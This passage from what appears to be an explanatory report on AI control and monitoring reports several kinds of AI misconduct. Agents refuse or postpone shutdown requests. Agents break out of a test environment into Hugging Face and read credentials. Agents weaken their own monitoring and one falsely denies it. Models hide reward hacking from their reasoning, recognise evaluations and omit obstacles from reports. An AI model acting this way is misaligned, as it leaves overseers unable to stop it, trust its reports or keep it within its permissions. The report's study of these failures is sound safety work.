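| Depth | Activations, the numbers passed from layer to layer | The activations themselves |
| Generation | The partly written reply | The choice of what to write next |
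| Interaction | The conversation or the outside world | The next message to the model |

The sensor in the controller for depth is a formula, fitted to labelled examples, that estimates a feature such as negativity from the activations. If the estimate is within set limits, the controller does nothing. Otherwise it makes the smallest change that brings the estimate back to the limit.

For example, suppose a layer has only two activations, 2 and 1, and the sensor multiplies them by 0.6 and 0.8 and adds the results. The reading is 2.0. If the limit is 1.5, the controller subtracts 0.3 from the first activation and 0.4 from the second, which lowers the reading to 1.5. Real layers have thousands of activations, but the calculation is the same. In experiments that Amo Alonso and Pavone summarise, a controller of this kind made Llama-3-8B's text less negative while keeping it natural, and slowed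 a simulated robot without reducing its success rate.

The arithmetic guarantees the formula's score but not the model's behaviour. If the formula has learned to recognise rude words rather than hostility, a politely worded threat will pass.

Nobody has yet combined controllers for all four processes. Amo Alonso and Pavone point out that researchers have designed and tested each controller separately, although a correction at one level changes the conditions at the levels nested inside it. For instance, a new prompt may change the target of the controller that steers the reply. They consider prompting the last line of defence, because the inner processes have finished by the time anyone can respond to a reply. They describe their proposal as a starting point rather than a finished theory.

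Their strongest claim is that a certificate based on such methods "holds independent of any particular prompt distribution", and they include the sampling test from *GenCtrl* among their examples. But Cheng and colleagues say that test's guarantees do not carry over to a new distribution of inputs. Amo Alonso is an author of both papers. The formulas support the more cautious statement, since p is a probability under the inputs that the tester chose. A regulator who accepted such a certificate would need to know which prompts it covered.

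### Whether agents stop when told to

An operator can tolerate a model that misses the requested formality, but must be able to stop an agent from every state, because a stopped agent takes no further actions that could cause losses. A failure to stop is therefore the closest of the failures in these experiments to the loss of control that makes every identified loss possible.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) tested seven current models as software agents. The researchers cut off records of agents at work, inserted a request to stop, and asked the model to continue. The agent could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. The 63,000 tests covered 150 tasks and sessions, six wordings of the request, and ten positions in each record.

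Most agents stopped when told to, but some kept working or asked for more time. This happened in 0.8 per cent of cases on bug-fixing tasks (SWE-bench Verified), 1.4 per cent in recorded conversations with real developers (SWE-chat), and 3.6 per cent on command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2). Two models, GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5, stayed at or below 0.3 per cent in all three settings, while Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7 per cent on the command-line tasks.

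The results were much worse when the agents had no way to check who had sent the request. Biyani and colleagues also hid false stop requests in files and query results that the agents read during their work, where the right response is to ignore them. The table gives the results for the command-line tasks:

| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no check | Stopped by a false request, no check |
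|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

The last two columns show the conflict between controllability and safety. Without a signature check, the agents that obeyed their operators most reliably were also the easiest for an outsider to stop. DeepSeek was a partial exception, but its result is uncertain because each model received only 32 false requests. The signature check eases the conflict because it lets an agent treat the two kinds of request differently, so "stopped" is in the operator's reachable set but not in anyone else's.

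In the developers' conversations, 61 per cent of the failures came after the agent had checked the sender's signature and found it valid. Some agents gave unfinished work as their reason. Others misread the request. Kimi, for example, was told to stop because its budget was nearly spent, and took this as a reason to finish the fix quickly. On the command-line tasks, the reason agents gave most often was that the request looked suspicious, but few of those agents had checked the signature.

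These refusals do not show that the agents wish to survive. Biyani and colleagues caution that an agent's stated reasons do not establish its motives. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) makes the same point about a small model that chooses between continuing and stopping. The remedy depends on the cause, because clearer wording might correct a misunderstanding but would not deter an agent determined to continue.

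The tests also miss some ways an agent could avoid being stopped. An agent that persuaded its operator never to send the request would count as fully compliant. Biyani and colleagues cite an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Agents may also behave better when they recognise a test. Two other models, used as judges, rated the transcripts from the two benchmarks as very likely to be evaluations. They gave the developers' conversations lower ratings, about the same as those for transcripts from real use.

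All these requests were messages, which a model can refuse to follow. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that a model's output becomes an action only when a conventional program carries it out. An operator can halt that program by revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model writes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to build stop mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning, where the agent cannot tamper with them. Keeping these mechanisms out of reach is harder when a coding agent has permission to change the software that runs it.

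Stopping an agent does not recall the emails it has sent or restore the files it has deleted. The Singapore document therefore also says operators should be able to reverse an agent's actions, and it makes whoever controls the agent's working environment responsible for reversing them. Operators still have to know when to stop an agent, and *The Law of Stop* warns that the system can manipulate the evidence they use to decide, for instance by deliberately failing a test of its abilities.

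## Tests of whether hazardous behaviour is detected

An operator must know that something is wrong to stop an agent in time. A detector is anything that provides this warning, such as a smoke alarm, a clerk who reads samples, or a second model that reads everything the first one writes. It needs a definition of the hazardous state, a signal that changes when the system enters that state, a threshold for raising the alarm, and enough time afterwards for somebody to act.

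The nightly message at the hypothetical hospital left staff enough time to act, but it tracked the total number of changes, which was almost the same when the agent deleted appointments that patients needed.

For learned systems, defining hazardous behaviour is often the hardest part of testing whether it is detected. The command to delete an appointment is the same whether or not the patient still needs it, so a monitor that receives only the command cannot distinguish a hazard from routine work. The time to prevent harm can also be short, and a person at an AI developer may not review a suspicious case until half an hour after the interaction ends.

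Detectors for learned systems differ mainly in what they examine:

| What the detector examines | Typical signal | A hazard it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | How much an input differs from the training data | An ordinary message that the agent misreads |
| Outputs or actions | Replies, commands and changes to files | A routine command in the wrong context |
| Written reasoning | Mentions of cheating or of a harmful plan | A harmful step that the reasoning never mentions |

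### Rare hazards and false alarms

Suppose an agent takes a million actions a day, of which 100 are hazardous. A monitor catches 95 per cent of the hazardous actions and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the others. Each day it misses five hazards and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or 0.9 per cent, are real. If each alarm takes two minutes to check, checking them all would occupy about 42 people for eight hours a day.

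Staff who find that 99 alarms in 100 are false may stop reading them. If they do, the detection rate d in the formula 1 − dc falls far below the monitor's 95 per cent, because a hazard counts as detected only when somebody who can act knows of it.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the monitor also catches fewer hazards. Suppose the monitor scores each action, and the scores of harmless and hazardous actions follow two bell curves of the same width. If the company raises the threshold until only one harmless action in 10,000 sets off an alarm, false alarms fall to about 100 a day, but the monitor catches only 60 of the 100 hazards.

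A second monitor that checks the first one's alarms can raise the share that are real. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, it passes on 90 of the 95 real alarms and about 100 of the false ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms are real. But if both monitors make the same mistakes, the second one removes few of the false alarms.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its Claude models' work after finding four incidents in which the models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. The first stage flagged 9.2 million records, or about 2 per cent, for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Reading these at two minutes each would take one person about 150 years of full-time work, so Claude did the second stage. It found the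 four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding four out of four incidents is limited evidence that the scan is reliable, because a scan that catches only 47 per cent of such incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty. Claude was also reviewing the work of Claude models, so it could have missed a kind of hazard that the whole family fails to recognise. An earlier, smaller scan had missed a set of records. As a result, Anthropic did not find the fourth incident, from January, until August, when it was collecting records for the independent evaluator METR. That was far too late to count as hazard detection in the sense used here.

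A missed hazard raises no alarm, so testers plant hazards and count how many the monitor catches. If it catches all 300 planted hazards, its true miss rate could still be about 1 per cent, because a monitor with that miss rate would catch all 300 about 5 per cent of the time. Showing with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 tests without a miss.

The bound also applies only to hazards like the planted ones. Suppose nine in ten real hazards resemble the tests, and the monitor misses 1 per cent of them. If the other tenth are of a kind nobody thought to plant, and the monitor misses 60 per cent of those, the overall miss rate is 6.9 per cent. The untested kind accounts for 6 of those 6.9 percentage points. More tests of the same sort would not reveal the higher miss rate.

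### Unfamiliar inputs

Models tend to be less reliable on inputs unlike their training data, so engineers want a warning about such inputs. The simplest detector uses the model's confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, flagged an input when the classifier's highest class probability was low. Other detectors measure how far the model's internal representation of an input is from those of the training examples, or use a second model to estimate how probable the input is.

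The last approach can fail badly. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) trained models on small photographs of things like dogs, horses and lorries, then tested them on photographs of house numbers. The models assigned higher probabilities to the house numbers than to the animals and lorries.

Better engineering can fix some detection failures, but others are mathematically unavoidable. Suppose the training inputs are numbers spread evenly between 10 and 20, and the unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly between 30 and 40 in one world and between 15 and 25 in another. The training data contain only familiar inputs, so they are the same in both worlds, and a learning method has no basis for producing a different detector for each. A detector that flags everything outside the range from 10 to 20 is perfect in the first world but misses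 half the unfamiliar inputs in the second. One that flags everything above 15 catches them all but also flags half the familiar inputs. Which detector is better in the second world depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, and that can't be learned from the training data either.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) formalised this kind of reasoning in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* They call detection learnable if a single method, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as desired to the best available detector, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are. They prove that no method can do this if familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap in any way. Even without overlap, learning fails for many families of detectors with limited flexibility when the number of possible inputs is infinite. It becomes possible under narrower conditions, for instance when there is no overlap, the number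 of possible inputs is finite and the family of detectors is flexible enough.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that no method of detecting unfamiliar inputs can guarantee better results than chance without some assumption about which of those inputs matter. A detector that accepts 99 per cent of familiar inputs must accept some region of possible inputs, and an unusual stream of inputs could fall entirely inside that region, so the detector would flag none of them.

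Such detectors can still be useful despite these proofs, because engineers usually know something about what could change. A hospital can test whether its detector flags images from a new scanner or messages in another language. But nobody can guarantee that a detector will flag everything unfamiliar, so a designer who relies on one should say which changes it covers.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a classifier's uncertainty and internal features show how it separates the categories it knows, not whether an input belongs to any of them. A classifier that has learned to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other if the picture contains a feature that separates the two. Li, Lu and colleagues find that larger models, more data and training on examples of unfamiliar inputs do not fix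 this mismatch.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss hazards that arise from familiar ones. The clinic's message that its Monday list was "closed" was ordinary, but the agent misread it. The detector would also add to the false alarms, because most unfamiliar inputs do no harm.

### What agents do and what they report

Monitoring an agent's actions shows directly what it does, but many users rely on the agent's own account of its work. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, show that this account can leave out problems. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle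 that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

An agent's closing message is feedback, and may be the only feedback that a busy user reads. Suppose an agent is asked to review 12 contracts, fails to open one of the files, and returns a fluent review of the other 11 without mentioning the failure. The user may well believe that the job is finished. Nothing in the message is false, so a monitor that checked only its text would probably pass it. A monitor that compared the message with the record of the agent's actions could catch the omission, because the record would show the failed attempt to open the file.

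OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. This is encouraging, but it helps only in products that include the instructions. The combined results also show that a single overall safety score can be misleading, because the new models behaved better in one respect but gave users less reason to trust their reports.

### Written reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor that reads these steps may find a harmful plan before the model carries it out, and the steps can also help explain a harmful action afterwards. Anthropic's researchers point out on the company's alignment blog that a model that misses a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises the harm and acts anyway. But they treat the written reasoning with caution because it may not faithfully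 reflect how the model reached its decision. OpenAI monitors the full records of GPT-6 Astra's work inside the company, including the chain of thought.

This signal can deteriorate during training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended.

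Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that during training, language about hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

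Of every 100 shortcuts at the start, about 89 appeared in the reasoning and 11 did not. If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26 per cent as the suspicious features, there were 126 by the end, and 46 of them did not appear in the reasoning, roughly four times as many as at the start. Anyone who tracked only the suspicious language would have seen a 61 per cent improvement while the problem got worse.

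The run was small, and Google did not use it for any production model. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. Two runs can't show how large the effect would be in another model, but Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Such a penalty might remove a source of feedback for the developer.

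Cheng raises a further problem with this kind of monitoring. Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, has an unusually strong ability to control what appears in its chain of thought, but nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures the ability did not yet exist. Anyone who relied on the model's reasoning at the time therefore did so without knowing how well the model could control it, although the ability alone does not show that the model hid anything.

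### Tests that a model recognises

Planted hazards are a poor guide to how a model behaves around real ones if the model can recognise that they are planted. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that references to being in an evaluation appeared much more often in GPT-6 Astra's reasoning than in that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra may recognise evaluations even more often than these references suggest, because it puts less of its reasoning into words.

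Apollo Research, which independently tested the model before its release, concluded that its low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" either way about the model's alignment. A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or to misbehave in 5 per cent of situations. If the model then passes 100 tests, the tester can be 99 per cent confident that it is safe. But if an unsafe model would recognise 95 per cent of the tests and behave well in them, the same 100 passes should raise the tester's confidence only from 50 to 56 per cent.

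Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI similarly conceded in an update that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh that absence alongside the model's awareness of evaluation and the limits of monitoring.

The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to its system card as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). The good results in the simulated workplace may well reflect better behaviour, but part of the improvement could come from better recognition of tests, and it is impossible to tell from the scores alone how much. Evidence from real use would help, and OpenAI has since described agents that weakened its safety monitoring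 during ordinary work.

### Safe now, but for how long?

In August 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

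These judgements are compatible because a model without the skills to cause a catastrophe won't cause one, even if its monitors miss everything. But AI developers gradually remove this protection as they build more capable models, and at some point safety begins to depend on detection. If a risk assessment would give a rating of "low" both before and after that point, the company cannot use it to determine when the point has passed.

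Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. But it lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale", which would make earlier models a poor guide to later ones. The report also lists the possibility that models recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

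METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for the automation of AI research. These findings are consistent, since a useful warning has to come while the risk is still low. But if evaluators and developers disagree about whether the threshold has been crossed, its definition or the measurements behind it are probably too vague to give a reliable warning.

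Jurkovic and colleagues describe their misalignment review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged the company's evidence without testing its monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the text, though it made no redactions. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

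### Teams in which nobody checks

Detection can also fail because everyone leaves it to somebody else. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for it in teams of AI agents. They gave the same task to a single agent and to a team of nine running on the same model, and repeated the experiment with five Claude models. The team's manager divided the work into eight parts and gave each to a different coding agent. The coding agents shared files but could not message one another.

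In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so a program that stayed within the budget could treat only 14 of the 100 test patients. Since 28 of them had sepsis, it could catch at most half the cases. The agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice, and the researchers used the share of cases caught as the safety score.

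Teams generally gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The order was different on a second task, a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation. There, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the others ranged from 12 to 17. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of a team on another task.

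To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues used another model to check the records of each run for whether any agent had tested the complete program, discovered that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams were less likely than single agents to take each of these steps. When agents in teams did see a problem, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else.

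The researchers also tried several ways of organising the team. The table gives the estimated gain in the sepsis safety score over the ordinary team, and the gain that remains after a statistical adjustment for testing, discovery and attempted repair:

| Arrangement | Gain over ordinary team | Gain after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
| Group chat | 13 points | 3 points |
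| Safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Safety document | 15 points | 14 points |
| Safety lead and document | 32 points | 12 points |

The safety lead is one of the coding agents, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. Appointing one restored most of the missing testing and repair. The safety document, in which the manager sets out the safety requirements for the whole system, appears to have helped by making each agent more cautious in its own part of the work, but it did not make agents test more. Using both was the most reliable arrangement on both software tasks, although it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 on the recommender. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems.

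The teams checked less, but that explains only part of the single agent's advantage. Adjusting for testing and discovery reduces the advantage from 24 points to 17, and also adjusting for attempted repair reduces it to 4. The split between detection and repair is rough, because an agent can't repair a harm that nobody has discovered, so the measure of repair partly reflects detection. In terms of the earlier formula, the teams seem to have had a lower d and a lower c.

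The statistical analysis links the missing checks to lower scores but does not prove that they caused them. The model that read the records also knew how each run had turned out, which may have influenced its judgements, though it had to quote evidence for every behaviour it marked. The explanation worked less well on the recommender task, and these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. The experiments with a safety lead are stronger evidence, because the researchers changed the arrangement themselves and the scores changed with it.

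Srinivasan and colleagues found a similar pattern when teams of agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With Opus 4.1, teams scored lower on ethics than a single agent, but adding an independent ethics lead raised their score above the single agent's. The researchers tested only Claude models, so teams built on other models may respond differently. Every agent in a team, including the safety lead, ran on the same model. Naming a lead can ensure that some agent looks for hazards, but a hazard that the model cannot recognise would still go undetected.

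## Accidents and incidents in deployed systems

Researchers who plant a hazard in a test know what to look for, but the people who might notice a problem in real use don't, and they are usually busy with other work. Unlike experiments, accident reports can show who could have seen the hazardous state in real use, who could have acted, how long they had, and which losses followed.

### Two road accidents and a power cut

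On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 110 metres away. The software labelled her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside marked crossings. Whenever the label changed, the software dropped the record of her earlier movement, so it did not predict that she would walk into the car's lane. It identified the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact.

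Even then, the car did not brake hard. Uber's engineers worried about false alarms, so they had programmed a one-second delay in which the software could check the hazard or the human operator could take over. By a rough calculation, if the car had begun braking at 7 metres per second squared when the software recognised the danger, it would still have hit Herzberg, but at just under 30 kilometres per hour instead of 63.

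The operator could have braked at any time, but she was looking at her phone until about a second before the impact. The Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. During the one second when the software was not permitted to brake hard, the operator was unaware of the hazard it had detected. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and reduced the crew from two operators to one. Its managers could review recordings of operators at work, but rarely did.

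In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about six metres underneath it. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise commissioned a report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel (2024), with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and it was programmed to pull over after a side impact. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and checked before driving on.

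The taxi's steering, motor and brakes all worked, but it carried out a usually safe manoeuvre in a situation that made it dangerous. The dragging lasted only seconds, so remote staff had no realistic chance to prevent it.

Regulators, who could halt the whole fleet, also needed to know what had happened. According to Quinn Emanuel, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. Cruise's representatives played a video without describing what it showed, and a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, three weeks after the accident.

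A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 overloaded the remote staff who support Waymo's driverless taxis. The cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask these staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo later said that the outage caused a spike in requests, and that the backlog left some cars waiting in the road and added to the congestion. Each car had correctly detected that something was unusual, but all of them relied on the same team, and a team with ample staff for an ordinary day can fail many cars at once. For example, if the team can answer 20 requests a minute and 60 arrive together, the last car waits three minutes.

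### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Their environments were meant to be isolated from the internet and from one another, and some safeguards were switched off so that the test would measure the agents' full ability.

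OpenAI reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and some may be impossible. Agents given these tasks often looked for a way to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

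OpenAI's staff had several warnings:

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents continued to use the board in June |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to agents using a message board during the test | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
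| 5 July | After a shared service crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it | Staff rebuilt the service, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security alert at 12:03 UTC pointed to unusual activity | Responders began stopping the test at 17:37 |
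| 20 July | Evidence linked the agents to the break-in | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the test |

The break-in took place from 11 to 13 July. People at OpenAI had seen part of the hazardous behaviour more than six weeks earlier, and the alert of 27 June came two weeks before the first intrusion. They could have stopped the test on both occasions. But those who saw the message board did not necessarily recognise what it could lead to. Even after the second alert, on 5 July, the board's existence and significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". As with the O-rings of *Challenger*, some people in the organisation had information that others needed.

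These decisions are easy to judge too harshly in hindsight. Security staff receive many alerts, and stopping a test for each one would disrupt the work. If 50 similar alerts had all turned out to be harmless, continuing on 27 June would have been more understandable than if this had been the only one. The number of similar alerts that turned out to be harmless would be more informative than an account of a single alert.

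The decision on 5 July is harder to defend, because responders had found that agents had administrator access. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it knew about but did not change the behaviour that led agents to attack the service, and on 8 July, one day after the tests resumed, agents found another way onto the internet.

By 19 July the time available was much shorter. Five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the test. During that time, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. Pausing the test within an hour of the alert would have stopped it about 100 minutes before the agents read the secrets. The stolen credentials show how quickly a loss of control can threaten detection, although OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used them to disable the tool.

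Hugging Face had even less warning. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one of its machines to having administrator access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the attackers moved through its systems over a weekend. The company detected the intrusion early the following week with the help of a language model that sorts security signals. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week".

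According to Fortune (2026), most of the agents' roughly 17,600 recorded actions failed. These failures were opportunities to detect the attack, but agents can make so many attempts that the evidence becomes hard to read. Hugging Face used another AI model to reconstruct the events in hours rather than days. Its staff first tried commercial models, but those models' safeguards against misuse blocked the requests because the evidence contained real attack code. The staff then turned to a model they could run on their own machines.

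### Would better monitoring have prevented it?

OpenAI states that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since many agents discussed their plans openly. But staff had already received alerts on 27 June and 5 July, so another alert would have helped only if they had responded differently.

OpenAI has also changed how it responds to alerts. Staff who receive a severe alert should now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This reverses the default, because on 27 June the test continued unless somebody decided to stop it. OpenAI is also building tools to end tests automatically when nobody answers an alert. These changes raise c in the formula 1 − dc, and better monitoring raises d.

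Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed this account of the alerts. Greenblatt (2026), one of METR's investigators, explains in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned remedies. METR's work is strong evidence about what the agents did, but it doesn't establish whether staff should have stopped them sooner.

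Stopping the agents also took more than one shutdown. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of internal models behind most of the attack. Staff then found another version and shut it down on 29 July. An operator can stop only the copies it knows about, so a complete shutdown depends on detecting all of them.

### A breach reported months later

In June 2026, another OpenAI agent breached a website holding statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, at least 72 days later, by writing to a public mailbox for reporting security problems. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called both the delay and the form of the notice unacceptable. The government set up a taskforce to investigate, and OpenAI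 said it was providing technical information to help.

iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent* reports that the agent had opened "public and non-public files". SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Albanese as saying that nobody was believed to have accessed personal information "at this stage". Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reports that the incident may have compromised three other government systems.

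The Australian government could have closed the weakness in its portal and checked its other systems at any point during the summer, but it didn't know it needed to. OpenAI may have discovered the breach late, which would call for better monitoring, or discovered it early and reported it late, which would call for firmer rules on telling victims. California's 15-day deadline for reporting critical incidents would not be enough, because those reports go to the state and not to a foreign government.

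In October, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that one agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that the cause could be harmless over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

These cases involve less obvious damage than the break-in, but they bear more directly on the argument that a system that cannot be governed or monitored carries every identified loss. An agent that reads a private file causes one disclosure, while one that weakens a monitor makes every hazard the monitor covers harder to notice. If staff had relied on the agent's false denial, they would have left the monitor weakened.

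### An order from outside

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for foreign nationals inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports the order, which came in a letter that a US official confirmed. Anthropic then disabled both models for everyone because restricting use by nationality alone would have been difficult, as SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) explains. Amo Alonso and Pavone write that the Commerce Department ordered a laboratory to disable two flagship models, but the order covered only foreign nationals' access.

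The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) analysed it. Lawfare summarises the reasons for the order given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI. In his account, a trusted partner of Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown that users could get round Fable's safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. The two sides disagree about whether the safeguards were adequate.

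Both models were unavailable to every customer within hours of the letter, according to the Miami Herald (2026). This shows that an outside authority can control a learned system through the company that runs it. Anthropic could withdraw the models that quickly because they ran on computers it controlled. A similar letter could not have made a model unavailable if thousands of people had already downloaded it.

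It is unclear whether the order prevented any loss, since nobody can observe what users would have done with the models. It did cause a loss, because customers who had nothing to do with the flaw lost a service. As with suspending the hospital's booking agent, whether the command was safe depends on the context, here on how dangerous the flaw was.

### Do the cases bear out "every loss"?

| Case | Hazardous state | Who could have seen it | Who could have acted | Time available | What followed |
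|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Car on course to hit a pedestrian | The operator, and engineers through the software they designed | The operator; the software after a delay | 5.6 seconds from first detection | One death |
| Cruise, 2023 | Taxi moving with a person underneath | Nobody on board; the software misread the impact | The software | Seconds | Serious injury; later, loss of the permits |
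| Waymo, 2025 | Cars stopped in the road | Remote staff | Remote staff, once they reached the request | Depended on the queue | Congestion and loss of service |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Agents outside their test environment | OpenAI's staff, and later Hugging Face's | The same people | Over six weeks from the first sighting | Stolen credentials, data and code |
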